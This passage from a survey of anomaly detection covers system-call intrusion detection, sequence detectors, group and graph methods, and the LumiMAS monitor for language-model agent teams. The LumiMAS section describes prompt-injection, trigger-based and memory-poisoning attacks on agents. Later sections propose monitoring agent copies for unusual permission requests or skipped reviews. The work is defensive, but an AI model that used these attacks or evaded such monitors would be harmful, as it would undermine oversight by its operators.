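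The 0.02 figure also comes from normal logs, so the agent sometimes skips testing in acceptable work, perhaps after fixing a typo in a comment. An alarm on every jump from edit to submit would go off after one normal edit in 50. Someone still has to decide whether skipping the test was reasonable for that change.

### System calls

The founding application of these ideas was intrusion detection. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) monitored system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, for instance to open a file. Inspired by the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones, they proposed defining a program's "self" as the short sequences of system calls it makes in normal use.

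The method slides a window along a normal trace and records which calls follow each call at one, two or more positions' distance. It then counts the pairs in a new trace that are missing from this record. In one small example the normal trace is

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close.

In the new trace, "open" replaces the second "mmap". Of the 18 pairs of calls up to three positions apart, four are missing from the record, including "open" directly followed by "open". This gives a mismatch rate of 22%. The method ignores each call's timing and arguments, such as the file name.

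Forrest and colleagues ran their main experiment on sendmail, a complicated mail program with several published security holes. They sent it 112 artificial messages to cover as many normal uses as possible and recorded more than 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, the record of normal behaviour had only about 1,500 entries, and few new patterns appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Other common programs, such as ftp and ping, had mismatch rates of about 5% to 32% against this record.

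The size of a deviation was a poor guide to whether it was malicious. Successful attacks on sendmail had mismatch rates of 0.3% to 4.2%, with the lowest rate coming from an attack that used a mail alias to overwrite files. When two accounts accidentally forwarded mail to each other in a loop, the rate was 1.8%, higher than in that attack and in one of the four runs of another attack.

The study did not establish a false positive rate. The normal messages produced no mismatches, partly because the researchers had added every new normal pattern to the record as they found it. They wanted to repeat the test on a mail server in regular use. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, later collected normal behaviour from artificial tests and live use.

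The method assumes that a program's short sequences of calls are consistent in normal operation. This is plausible because the code of most programs does not change while they run, and the calls occur at fixed places in it. The method also assumes that an attack will produce some unusual short sequences. This second assumption fails if an intruder logs in with someone else's password, or takes a file in the moment before a program restricts access to it, because the program may then make only its normal calls.

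The approach was still influential. Lee, Stolfo and Chan (1997), in *Learning Patterns from Unix Process Execution Traces for Intrusion Detection*, used machine learning to generalise from recorded sequences and separated all the abnormal sendmail runs from the normal ones in their test traces. Somayaji (2002), in *Operating System Stability and Security through Process Homeostasis*, extended the Linux kernel to slow down a program when its system calls become unusual. If the program was in fact working properly, slowing it down is presumably less harmful than shutting it down.

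### Why no technique won everywhere

Researchers developed most of these techniques for one kind of data, such as system calls or proteins, and tested them only on that kind. *A Reference Based Analysis Framework for Understanding Anomaly Detection Techniques* (Chandola, Mithal and Kumar) compared eight of them on ten public data sets and six artificial ones. The public sets were five protein families, two sets of sendmail traces and three weeks of audit records from a computer in a simulated network run for DARPA, the US defence research agency. All eight techniques learned from normal sequences only, and the public test sets had 20 normal sequences for every anomalous one.

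Their main measure was the share of real anomalies among the highest-scoring sequences. If a test set contained 50 anomalies, they checked the 50 sequences with the highest scores. The table gives the average share for four of the eight techniques, calculated from their results.

| Technique | Proteins | Sendmail | DARPA | Artificial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (kernel) | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
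| t-STIDE (window) | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Fixed-history Markov | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Variable-history Markov | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

The fixed-history Markov technique had the best average on the public data but the worst of these four on the artificial data. Techniques also didn't always do well on the kind of data they were developed for. The variable-history technique came from research on proteins but did poorly on them, and t-STIDE came from research on system calls but did worse than the nearest-neighbour technique on sendmail. These figures are also somewhat optimistic, because each technique ran with the settings that had given it the best results overall.

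The differences depend largely on what the anomalies look like. The kernel technique works well when anomalous sequences differ from normal ones throughout. In one of the sendmail sets, the average similarity to the training data was 0.99 for normal sequences and 0.38 for anomalous ones, and the nearest-neighbour technique found 94% of the anomalies. In the first week of the DARPA data, the averages were 0.97 and 0.88, and it found only 20%. Its AUC that week was 0.75, but only two of its ten highest-scoring sequences were real anomalies.

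Window and Markov techniques differ most in how they treat rare sequences in the training data. Suppose the training data contains one intrusion, and the same intrusion happens again. Its windows each have a count of only 1, so t-STIDE still flags them. The fixed-history Markov technique divides the count of each window by the count of its opening events. Both counts are likely to be 1, so the probability is about 1 and the technique accepts the intrusion. If the rare sequence was legitimate work, such as a yearly backup, the Markov technique is right to accept it and t-STIDE raises a false alarm. The counts are the same in both cases, so no formula based on them alone can distinguish the intrusion from the backup.

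When a history is new, the variable-history technique substitutes a shorter, more familiar one. This hurt it on most of the public data, where unfamiliar histories were the best evidence of an anomaly. It did better on artificial data in which the normal sequences contained many rare patterns. The worst of the eight techniques was a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a few unobserved states generate the events. It averaged only 0.07 on the public data, apparently because that assumption was wrong for those data.

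*Anomaly detection for symbolic sequences and time series data* (Chandola, 2009) reports that two newer techniques did better than the best earlier one on each data set. Both describe each sequence by its proportions of common and rare windows, then look for sequences with unusual proportions. The techniques were designed using an analysis of these same data sets, so success on new data would be more convincing.

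### LumiMAS

An agent's log contains text, timings and costs as well as a list of actions. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) uses all of these to detect failures in teams of language-model agents. Solomon and colleagues, of Ben-Gurion University and Fujitsu, presented it in 2026 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents.

LumiMAS records seven types of event: the start and end of the whole application, the start and end of each agent's work, each call to a language model, each use of a tool, and each error. The entries include inputs, outputs, durations and the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads or writes). The log covers the entire workflow in chronological order, so it can show an error passing from one agent to the next. Unlike graph detectors, LumiMAS does not represent the team as a network of who messaged whom.

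The detector consists of three autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. After training on normal runs, they reconstruct similar runs well, so a large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly.

- The performance detector reads 35 numbers for each agent's turn, including its duration, token counts, tool failures and repeated actions.
- The text detector reads a numerical representation of the meaning of each language-model output.
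- The combined detector takes the compressed representations from the other two and learns to reconstruct them together.

The first two use LSTM networks, which process a sequence step by step and retain information about earlier steps. Unlike a Markov model with a fixed history, an LSTM can in principle connect events that are far apart in the log.

#### The experiment

Solomon and colleagues tested LumiMAS on seven applications with three to five agents each. Five of these were two versions of a trip planner, a story writer, a generator of Instagram posts and a team that analysed home inspection reports. The other two were question-answering systems built to provoke hallucinations (made-up information) and social bias. For each application, the researchers simulated more than 2,000 normal runs. The validation and test sets had 200 logs each, half of them with failures.

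In the main experiment the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have long since overtaken. Apart from hallucination and bias, the failures came from deliberate attacks:

- Three direct prompt injections put malicious instructions or content into the user's input. One made the agent produce badly formatted output and waste computation, one supplied false information, and one changed an agent's behaviour when a condition such as its name was met.
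- An indirect prompt injection placed instructions on a web page that lured the agent into following one deceptive link after another.
- Memory poisoning put false information into a database that the agents consulted.

The main baseline used the larger model GPT-4o as a judge, which read each agent's input and output and looked for failures. A second judge could also search the web. LogBERT, a neural network that learns the normal order of log events, was the most similar to the system-call methods. The researchers added specialised detectors for hallucinations and bias, such as one that repeated a task several times and checked whether the answers agreed.

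#### Detection and false alarms

Each cell of the table gives the share of failures found, followed by the false positive rate. The direct injection figures are averages over the three attacks.

| Failure | LumiMAS, combined | LumiMAS, text only | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 65% / 12% | 63% / 20% | 21% / 6% |
| Bias | 65% / 33% | 67% / 44% | 93% / 11% |
| Direct injection | 84% / 24% | 87% / 23% | 90% / 49% |
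| Indirect injection | 94% / 6% | 91% / 9% | 97% / 87% |
| Memory poisoning | 61% / 65% | 71% / 28% | 89% / 30% |

Over the seven failure scenarios, the combined detector had an average accuracy of 75% and a false positive rate of 27%, compared with about 71% and 40% for the GPT-4o judge. The judge was much better at detecting bias and memory poisoning, but it flagged most normal runs of the Instagram application.

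The results do not really support Solomon and colleagues' description of the combined detector as the most stable of their three. Its accuracy on memory poisoning was 48%, slightly worse than a coin toss, and the text detector had better averages across the seven scenarios, with 77% accuracy and a false positive rate of 25%. Feeding the performance and text data into a single autoencoder from the start raised the F1 for memory poisoning from 0.54 to 0.75, but made detection of hallucinations and bias somewhat worse.

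LogBERT, which uses only the order of events, had an F1 of 0.96 for the indirect injection, slightly above the combined detector's 0.94, because following link after link changes the sequence of events. It did poorly on direct injections, with a false positive rate of 72%. An agent that has accepted false information about a city may plan a trip there in exactly the usual steps, in which case only the text reveals the problem.

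Performance also varied with the platform and the model. On a second version of the trip planner, built with different software, the combined detector had a false positive rate of 38%, compared with 9% for the text detector and 8% to 10% for the judge. When the agents ran on o3-mini, another small OpenAI model, the combined detector's F1 for hallucinations fell from 0.73 to 0.60. These agents wrote less text, so the detector may have had less information to use.

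Half of the test logs contained failures, far more than one would expect in a usable product. If only one run in 100 failed, the combined detector, at its rates for direct injections, would raise about 28 false alarms for every failure it found.

#### Cost

LumiMAS's clearest advantage is speed. The combined detector took 0.057 seconds per log on average, while the fastest judge took 8.4 seconds. The detector used no language-model tokens, while the GPT-4o judge used roughly 2,200 to 6,600 per log. Training the detector for the trip planner took less than five minutes on a GPU, or a little over an hour on a CPU.

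A language-model agent can then review each alarm and dismiss those that look harmless. This reduced the false positive rate by about 60% on average. It also reduced recall, sometimes considerably, though the researchers call the loss slight. For the false-information attack on the first trip planner, the combined detector's recall fell from 90% to 75%. The review took about 7 to 14 seconds and thousands of tokens, but only for logs that had raised an alarm. A quick detector followed by a slower review is probably more practical than a judge that reads every log, as long as the detector doesn't miss too much.

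### Assumptions carried over from system calls

The oldest assumption is that events come from a fixed vocabulary. A Unix program has fewer than 200 system calls available, so a detector can learn which short sequences are normal. LumiMAS is more flexible because its text detector accepts any wording, but it still depends on a stable set of tools. When Solomon and colleagues gave the trip planner a new tool for checking the weather, the false positive rate rose from 25% to 89%. Rewording an agent's description without changing its meaning raised the rate only to 27%. A company that often adds tools would have to collect new normal runs and retrain the detector each time.

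For agents that write their own commands, an analyst can keep the vocabulary fixed by grouping the commands into broad types such as "edit" and "test". This loses detail. If the log records only "test", submitting after a failed test looks the same as submitting after a successful one. Splitting the event into "test passed" and "test failed" solves that problem, but the analyst has to think of the distinction beforehand.

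A second assumption is that the workflow repeats. All the applications in the LumiMAS study had a fixed team of agents and a fixed kind of task, so the detector could learn from thousands of similar runs. Sendmail was repetitive because its code was static. An agent on an open-ended task, such as investigating why a website is slow, may reasonably take different steps every time. Many of its normal sequences would be new to the detector, so novelty would be weak evidence of a fault. Comparing the run with others on similar tasks may help, if enough of them exist.

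Finally, all these detectors need clean training runs. In the attack experiments, a "benign" run seems to mean one that nobody attacked, and the agents may still have invented facts in some of these runs. A detector trained on them would classify occasional inventions as normal. The risk grows if a company retrains on recent logs to keep up with drift, because those logs may contain unnoticed faults. Reviewing the rarest sequences before training would catch some of these faults, but not those that had already become common.

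## Groups whose members are distributed in an unusual way

Group anomaly detection judges whole sets of members, such as the agents on a team or the accounts that share a payment card. It represents each set by the distribution of its members' features and compares that distribution with those of normal groups. Unlike sequence detectors, it ignores the order of events.

In *Group Anomaly Detection using Flexible Genre Models*, Xiong, Póczos and Schneider distinguish, as Foorthuis does, between point-based anomalies, whose members are individually unusual, and distribution-based anomalies, whose members are individually normal but form an unusual mixture. Their example of a group anomaly is an article containing both "machine learning" and "gummy bears", neither of which would be surprising on its own.

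*A Survey on Social Media Anomaly Detection* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2016) describes group detection as a function that scores every subset of a network. There are far too many subsets to test them all, as in the earlier example of 1,000 agents, so an analyst who doesn't already know the groups needs a way to narrow the search.

### A team made up entirely of type B

Suppose 60% of a company's agents normally do type A work, 30% do type B and 10% do type C. On one team of 20, every agent does type B work. No single agent on the team is unusual, since type B work is common. But if the agents' types of work were independent, the chance of all 20 doing type B would be about 1 in 29 billion (0.3^20).

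The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a group's proportions q are from the normal proportions p:

D = Σ q_i × ln(q_i / p_i).

For the all-B team, D is ln(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). The likelihood-ratio statistic is 2 × (number of members) × D, or about 48. If the members are independent and the team is normal, the statistic exceeds 9.2 only about 1% of the time. That threshold is approximate for small teams, but 48 is far above it.

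The table compares this statistic with the average of the members' anomaly scores. A member's score is −ln(p), which is 0.51 for A, 1.20 for B and 2.30 for C.

| Team | Divergence (nats) | Likelihood-ratio statistic | Average individual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 A, 6 B, 2 C | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 9 A, 9 B, 2 C | 0.05 | 2.1 | 1.00 |
| 90 A, 90 B, 20 C | 0.05 | 21 | 1.00 |
| 16 A, 4 C | 0.37 | 15 | 0.87 |
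| 20 B | 1.20 | 48 | 1.20 |

The team of 16 As and 4 Cs has nearly the same average score as a normal team, because its extra As offset its extra Cs. The statistic exceeds the threshold because the team has no Bs. The teams in the second and third rows have the same proportions, but only the larger one raises an alarm, because the same deviation is less likely to occur by chance among 200 agents.

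### When there are several kinds of normal team

A single set of normal proportions works badly if a company has different kinds of team. Suppose two-thirds of its teams are 80% A, 10% B and 10% C, and the rest are 20% A, 70% B and 10% C. The overall mix is still 60/30/10. A typical B-heavy team, with 4 As, 14 Bs and 2 Cs, has a statistic of 15 and raises a false alarm. A team of 40 that exactly matches the overall mix has a statistic of 0, although it resembles neither kind. Its statistic is 13 when compared with the A-heavy teams and 32 with the B-heavy ones.

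Xiong and colleagues' flexible genre model solves this by learning several typical mixtures, which they call genres. The model assumes that each group arises in four steps:

1. The group gets a genre.
2. The genre determines, with some random variation, the group's proportions of each type.
3. The group gets its own version of each type, which may differ slightly from the version in other groups.
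4. Each member gets a type, and then features typical of that type.

After fitting the model to data, the analyst calculates two scores for each group. The distribution-based score is high if the group's proportions are improbable under every genre, and the point-based score is high if its versions of the types are improbable. The method requires known groups and assumes that the order of members doesn't matter. The version for numerical data also assumes that each type forms a bell-shaped cluster.

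Xiong and colleagues tested the flexible genre model on 50 artificial groups of about 100 points each. The points came from three clusters, and normal groups drew on them either equally or in proportions of 84/8/8. They injected two groups with unusual proportions, such as 8/84/8, and one group of points from the empty space between the clusters. Two older mixture models found the groups with unusual proportions but missed the third group, because they assigned its points about equally to the three clusters and the mixture looked normal. The flexible genre model found all three because it also checked whether each group's types were normal. The test used only three anomalies, in data that closely matched the model's assumptions, so it shows why the extra score is useful but provides little evidence about error rates in practice.

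### Comparing distributions with a kernel

Muandet and Schölkopf (2013), in *One-Class Support Measure Machines for Group Anomaly Detection*, do not assume that members fall into types. Their method starts from a kernel k(x, y), which measures how similar two members are. A common choice is exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical members and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows.

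The kernel mean embedding of a distribution P is the function

μ_P(y) = the average of k(x, y) over members x drawn from P.

A group's embedding gives, at any point y, the average similarity between y and the group's members. The similarity between two groups is the average of k(x, y) over all pairs with one member from each group. With the kernel above, two different distributions never have the same embedding, so the embedding preserves differences in spread and correlation as well as in the average.

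In the A, B, C example, let the kernel be 1 for two members of the same type and 0 otherwise. The embedding is then the list of proportions. A normal team is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the all-B team is (0, 1, 0). Their similarity is 0.3, while the similarity between two normal teams is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46.

A one-class classifier then draws a boundary around most of the training groups' embeddings. The analyst sets a parameter ν that limits the share of training groups allowed to fall outside. In its simplest form, the method flags groups with low similarity to a weighted average of the training groups. This can fail because an all-A team would have a similarity of 0.6 to the normal mix, which is higher than a normal team's. For real data, Muandet and Schölkopf use a second kernel based on the distance between embeddings. The all-A team is 0.51 from the normal mix and the all-B team is 0.93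 away, so both can stand out.

One of their experiments simulated the search for the Higgs boson, which shows up as a slight excess of certain collisions. They generated 120 groups of 200 to 500 particles, 20 of which included Higgs events. The best method's AUC was between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the particle's assumed mass. Support measure machines and nearest-neighbour methods for groups did about equally well, while a point detector that used only each group's average failed. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers reported each method's result with its best settings.

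The method assumes that groups are independent samples from a common source and that members are independent within each group. Later work replaces the kernel with neural networks. For example, in *Group Anomaly Detection using Deep Generative Models*, Chalapathy, Toth and Chawla (2018) treat each image as a group of pixels and look for images with irregular mixtures.

### Searching for groups of similar records

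When the groups are unknown, an analyst can look for records that resemble one another. *Detecting Patterns of Anomalies* (Das, 2009), a Carnegie Mellon University thesis, does this for categorical records, whose fields contain names or codes. A shipping record, for example, might list a container's port of arrival and shipping line.

Das developed a method for detecting groups of records that are individually suspicious but have only a few values in common. A smuggler might vary everything about a shipment except the port, because he has access to only one. "Anomaly pattern detection" first flags suspicious records with a point detector. It then checks whether the share of flagged records is higher than in the training data for each value, such as "port = Seattle", and each small combination of values. A correction for multiple testing limits false alarms.

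"Anomalous group detection" is for records that are very similar to one another but may each look ordinary. It learns a Bayesian network from normal records and then scores a candidate group S by

F(S) = Π P(record | the other records in S) / P(record | normal data),

where the product runs over all the records in S. The score is high when the records predict one another well but the normal model predicts them poorly. Leaving each record out of its own prediction is essential. Without this step, the model would fit every new record it was given, and the group would keep growing as dissimilar records joined it.

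For the all-B team, F is about 15 billion. This score means little if the analyst doesn't already know which agents are on the team, because any 20 type B agents from across the company would score the same. The search starts a group from each record in turn and keeps adding whichever record raises F most, until no addition raises it. It is more useful when records have enough fields that near-copies are rare in normal data. Das proposes repeating the search on random samples of normal data to see how often chance produces an equally high score.

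In one experiment, Das trained the detectors on 100,000 records of containers shipped from Asia and tested them on 1,000 others. To create an anomalous group, he copied one record 50 times and changed up to two fields in each copy. He scored the detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision at different levels of recall. A point detector based on the Bayesian network scored 0.429. The table shows the results for the two group methods as the anomalies became fewer or less alike.

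| Injected anomalies | Anomalous group detection | Anomaly pattern detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50 similar records | 0.957 | 0.720 |
| 25 similar records | 0.581 | 0.581 |
| 10 similar records | 0.524 | 0.638 |
| Records not similar to one another | 0.300 | 0.471 |

Group detection therefore works well only with large groups of very similar records. The changed fields also made the individual records somewhat unusual, so this was not purely a test of detecting groups whose members look ordinary on their own.

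The best method also depends on the purpose. Das simulated an anthrax attack in the records of hospital emergency departments. Group detection was best at identifying which patients the attack had affected, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.729, compared with 0.479 for the point detector. But an older method that compares the numbers of patients matching simple rules was better at detecting whether an attack had happened, with an AUC of 0.984, compared with 0.932 for group detection.

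### Inferring groups from links and behaviour

Links between members can also help identify the groups. The usual approach first divides a network into groups using its links and then looks for groups with unusual features, so mistakes in the first step carry over to the second. *GLAD* (Yu, He and Liu, 2014) finds the groups and detects the unusual ones at the same time.

One model gives every person a group and a role. The probability of a link between two people depends on their groups, and a person's activities depend on their role. Each group has its own proportions of roles, and a group is anomalous if its proportions differ from the normal pattern. A fitting procedure repeatedly updates the estimated groups, roles and proportions until they stop changing, so people's activities can help determine which group they belong to.

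GLAD assumes that all groups draw on the same roles, and the analyst must fix the numbers of groups and roles in advance. Its basic anomaly score adds up −ln(p) over a group's members, where p is the normal probability of each member's role. This sum grows with group size, so in the A, B, C example the all-B team of 20 would score 24, less than the average of 27 for a normal team of 30. Dividing by the number of members would fix this but would give the average individual score, which misses the team of 16 As and 4 Cs. Yu and colleagues avoided both problems in one of their artificial tests by comparing each group's estimated role proportions directly with the normal ones.

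A test on real text used 40 groups of papers from KDD, a data-mining conference, mixed with 10 groups from another conference. Papers that shared an author were linked, and the 10 highest-scoring groups were treated as anomalies. GLAD's accuracy was between 0.25 and 0.45, depending on the other conference. It beat all four two-step methods in every case, but if accuracy means the share of the ten that were correct, guessing would score about 0.20. Finding the groups and judging them at the same time is evidently still difficult.

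A dynamic version of GLAD detects sudden changes in a group's proportions. In US Senate votes from 2005 and 2006, it flagged a change among the Democrats around the time Senator Joseph Lieberman lost his party's primary and became an independent. Yu and colleagues caution against concluding that this event caused the change.

### Traffic from connected devices

Khettaf, Djenouri and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Collective Anomaly Detection in IoT Systems*, look for attacks in traffic from devices such as cameras and smart meters. Many of these attacks consist of ordinary-looking requests that overwhelm a server by their number. Their method, UGCAD, works as follows:

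1. It treats each network packet as a node and links it to the most similar packets.
2. A graph neural network converts each node into a short list of numbers and learns to reconstruct the links from these lists.
3. A clustering algorithm groups nodes with similar lists.
4. Each cluster's anomaly score is the average reconstruction error of its nodes.
5. The method merges clusters that lie close together, treats these as mostly normal, and uses their scores to set the alarm threshold for the rest.

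UGCAD doesn't need the groups to be known in advance, but it assumes that some members of an anomalous cluster look abnormal individually. Averaging the members' errors could miss a cluster in which each member looks normal but the mixture is unusual, as averaging individual scores does in the A, B, C example.

UGCAD's results differed greatly between two data sets in which 20% of the traffic was anomalous. On CICIoT2023, which contains real traffic from 105 devices, its AUC was close to 1, and the best traditional point detector scored 0.75. On ToN-IoT, which contains traffic from a simulated network, UGCAD scored 0.61 and the best point detector 0.58.

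Khettaf and colleagues nevertheless report that UGCAD found 90% of the anomalies in the same ToN-IoT setting, with an accuracy of 94%. Those figures would imply an AUC of at least 0.8 if the alarms depended only on the anomaly score. Merging normal clusters may therefore account for much of the reported performance. As the share of anomalies fell from 20% to 5%, recall varied between 0.67 and 0.94 without a steady decline.

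### Coordinated accounts on AI services

AI companies already look for groups of customer accounts whose combined behaviour is suspicious. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy abilities of its Claude models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Fortune (2026) reported the claims as allegations.

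The accounts produced over 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 each. Many of the prompts, such as a request for expert data analysis with transparent reasoning, looked harmless individually. According to Anthropic, the pattern became clear when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability. In the DeepSeek case, the accounts also sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods.

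Anthropic says it has built classifiers, "behavioral fingerprinting" systems and tools for finding coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts. It detected the MiniMax campaign while the campaign was still running. This is pooled monitoring in practice, but Anthropic gives no algorithm, baseline or error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how many campaigns it missed or how many legitimate customers it flagged. Shared payment methods also connect accounts without any comparison of distributions.

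Testing a set of accounts for an unusual mix of requests, as in the A, B, C example, is a proposal, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it does this. A provider could group accounts by payment method and classify each account by its main type of request. If every account in a group made type B requests, four accounts would exceed the threshold of 9.2. If only one account in five belonged to the campaign and the rest sent ordinary traffic, the group would need about 106 accounts to exceed it.

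Anthropic describes a reselling network that managed more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. If the provider could identify a group that large, it could easily test it, but the test would be too sensitive to small changes. With 20,000 accounts, a change from 60% A and 30% B to 61% and 29% gives a statistic of 10, which is enough for an alarm. The provider would do better to rank large groups by their divergence, which doesn't grow with group size.

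Legitimate customers can also look coordinated. Students on the same course may work at the same hours, send nearly identical prompts and use accounts that share a payment method. A genre model would compare them with groups of students on other courses, which should reduce false alarms if the provider has enough examples of such groups.

### Copies of the same agent

Using these methods on copies of a company's own agents is also only a proposal. Das, Xiong, Muandet, Yu and their co-authors tested their detectors on data such as shipping records, simulated particles and conference papers, not on AI agents. An operator could compare the mix of actions across a team's copies with the mix in earlier teams. If 30% of copies normally requested extra permissions during a task, a team in which all 20 copies did so might be worth investigating.

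The main difficulty is again correlation between members. Suppose the 20 agents are four sets of five copies, and the copies in each set always make the same choice. Only four choices are then independent, and the probability that all four are B is 0.3^4, or 0.8%, instead of one in 29 billion. A company with hundreds of such teams would see this regularly. If all 20 agents received the same instruction, their agreement might not be surprising.

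Using earlier teams of copies as the baseline would help, because their proportions already reflect how much copies tend to agree. A genre model could learn that all-B teams are fairly common even though only 30% of agents do type B work overall. This approach requires records from many teams with similar tasks, and a new model or new instructions could change how much copies agree.

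## Unusual nodes, links and subgraphs

A team of agents can have a normal mix of actions but abnormal connections. Suppose a coding agent starts sending its files straight to the deployment agent, bypassing the reviewer. This creates a link that does not normally exist, but comparing distributions of actions would not reveal it because both agents still do their usual type of work.

To find such anomalies, an analyst represents the data as a graph. The nodes are agents, people or accounts, and the edges are relations between them, such as messages or payments. Both nodes and edges can have attributes, such as an agent's role or the number of messages between two agents.

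### What can be anomalous in a graph

Ranshous, Shen and colleagues, in *Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Networks*, sort anomalies in changing graphs by the part of the graph that is unusual:

- **A node.** One computer becomes much more active than usual on the day a virus spreads, perhaps because the virus started there.
- **An edge.** Two people who normally exchange 10 messages a day suddenly exchange 25, or a link appears between two communities that rarely mix.
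- **A subgraph.** Travel times rise on all the roads around one junction, which suggests an accident, or a community splits in two.
- **The whole graph.** An "event" is a brief departure, such as a day when almost everyone contacts everyone else. A "change" lasts until the next change.

Ekle and Eberle (2024), in *Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Graphs*, use the same node, edge and subgraph levels to classify newer methods. Research on single snapshots often divides anomalies instead into structural anomalies, which have unusual links, and contextual anomalies, which have unusual attributes.

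Akoglu's (2012) Carnegie Mellon thesis, *Mining and Modeling Real-world Networks*, describes a way to detect changes in the whole graph. The method measures several features of every node in each time window, summarises them as a "behaviour" vector, and compares that vector with a summary of earlier windows. The same nodes must be identifiable over time, so a company that creates new agents for every task would have to match them by role instead.

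### Rare substructures

Little research dealt with anomalies in graphs when Noble and Cook (2003), in *Graph-based anomaly detection*, introduced two methods for finding them. Both build on Subdue, a program that looks for the substructure (a pattern of labelled nodes and edges) that compresses a graph most. Subdue replaces each instance of a substructure S with a single node and then minimises

DL(G | S) + DL(S),

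where DL(S) is the number of bits needed to describe S, and DL(G | S) is the number needed to describe the graph G after the replacement. A large pattern that occurs often saves the most bits.

Noble and Cook's first method looks instead for rare patterns. Rarity alone is a poor score because large patterns are nearly always rare, and the whole graph occurs only once. The method therefore multiplies a pattern's number of nodes by its number of instances and treats low values as anomalous. In a graph of 500 nodes, the whole graph scores 500. The two-node pattern "coder sends to reviewer" scores 180 if it occurs 90 times, and "coder sends to deployer" scores 2 if it occurs once. The labels have to be general for this to work, because if every agent had a unique label, every node would score 1.

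The second method compares separate subgraphs, such as one for each network connection. Subdue compresses the whole graph several times, each time using the best pattern it can find. Each subgraph starts with a score of 1 and loses more if the early rounds compress much of it:

A = 1 − (1/n) × Σ (n − i + 1) × c_i,

where n is the number of rounds and c_i is the share of the subgraph that round i compresses away. With three rounds, a subgraph that loses 60% in the first and 20% in the second scores 0.27. One that loses only 20%, and only in the third, scores 0.93 and is much more anomalous.

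Noble and Cook also proposed measuring a graph's irregularity by its conditional entropy, the average number of bits needed to describe what surrounds a known substructure. The entropy is 0 bits if a coder's next link always leads to a reviewer, and 3 bits if it is equally likely to lead to any of eight agents. A highly irregular graph contains many rare patterns, so finding one there is weak evidence that something is wrong.

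### Small departures from the commonest pattern

Fraud that imitates legitimate activity may differ only slightly from the normal pattern. GBAD, described by Eberle, Holder and Cook in *Identifying Threats Using Graph-based Anomaly Detection*, looks for these small differences. It uses Subdue to find the pattern that compresses the graph most, then runs three algorithms, each for a different type of departure from that pattern.

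Suppose the normal pattern for a software task is planner, coder, reviewer.

- **GBAD-MDL looks for changed labels.** It multiplies the number of changes needed to restore the normal pattern by the number of times the variant occurs, and low scores are anomalous. If a second coder replaces the reviewer in one task, the score is 1 × 1 = 1. If a security specialist replaces the reviewer in 40 tasks, the score is 40.
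- **GBAD-P looks for additions.** Suppose 200 tasks have one extra link, which leads to a shared log in 199 of them and to an outside address in the other. The outside link has a probability of 1/200, or 0.005, and is the more anomalous.
- **GBAD-MPS looks for missing parts**, such as a task that nobody reviewed. Like GBAD-MDL, it gives the lowest scores to rare variants that are close to the normal pattern.

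A one-off variant that differs from the normal pattern in six places gets a GBAD-MDL score of 6, so it ranks as less anomalous than the task with the second coder. This ranking makes sense for catching imitators, but not for detecting agents that have broken down.

Eberle and colleagues based one test on a real drug seizure in Florida. Their simulated shipment stopped at an extra port and lacked some financial information. GBAD-P found the extra port and GBAD-MPS found the missing information, while GBAD-MDL found neither. They also injected small anomalies into 200 real cargo records. GBAD found all of them, with false alarms in only two tests. An ordinary clustering method found the changed values but none of the additions or deletions, because it requires every record to have the same fields.

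The results were weaker on the KDD Cup 1999 data, which contain simulated attacks on a military network. Each test had 49 normal connections and one attack. GBAD-MDL found every attack, but 58% of the tests also produced false alarms. The other two algorithms found only about half of the attacks. The results were weaker partly because several attacks differed greatly from normal connections, whereas GBAD assumes that anomalies differ only slightly.

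GBAD-MDL still did better than Noble and Cook's methods on these data. It reported an average of 7.2 anomalies for each real attack, compared with 8.6 for their rare-substructure method. The 8.6 average excludes two types of attack on which that method did extremely badly. The attack's average rank was 3.0 with GBAD-MDL and 4.75 with their subgraph method.

Some of GBAD's discoveries are hard to evaluate. In e-mails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, it flagged the only message dated 1 October 2001 with the subject "Targets". The message was unusual, but Eberle and colleagues give no evidence that it was related to the fraud. GBAD-MDL was also slow, taking 22 minutes to almost 13 hours on graphs of 10,000 nodes.

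### OddBall and the neighbourhood of a node

OddBall, a method in Akoglu's thesis, examines each node's egonet, meaning the node, its neighbours and all the links among them. In *Graph-based Anomaly Detection and Description*, Akoglu, Tong and Koutra (2014) class it as a feature-based method. Such methods describe each node by a few numbers, so that an ordinary outlier detector can find the unusual nodes.

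Consider a node with 20 neighbours. If none of the neighbours are linked to one another, the egonet is a star with 20 edges. If all of them are, it is a clique with 20 + (20 × 19)/2 = 210 edges. Most real egonets are in between, because some of a person's friends usually know each other. Akoglu found that the typical number of edges follows a power law,

E = C × N^α,

where N is the number of nodes in the egonet. The exponent α would be about 1 if all egonets were stars and about 2 if they were cliques. It was between 1.10 and 1.66 in the graphs she studied.

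A node's anomaly score depends on its distance from this curve. If E is the actual number of edges and Ê is the number the power law predicts, the score is

(max(E, Ê) / min(E, Ê)) × ln(|E − Ê| + 1).

For the Enron e-mails, Akoglu's fitted curve predicts about 80 edges for an egonet of 21 nodes. The table shows the resulting scores.

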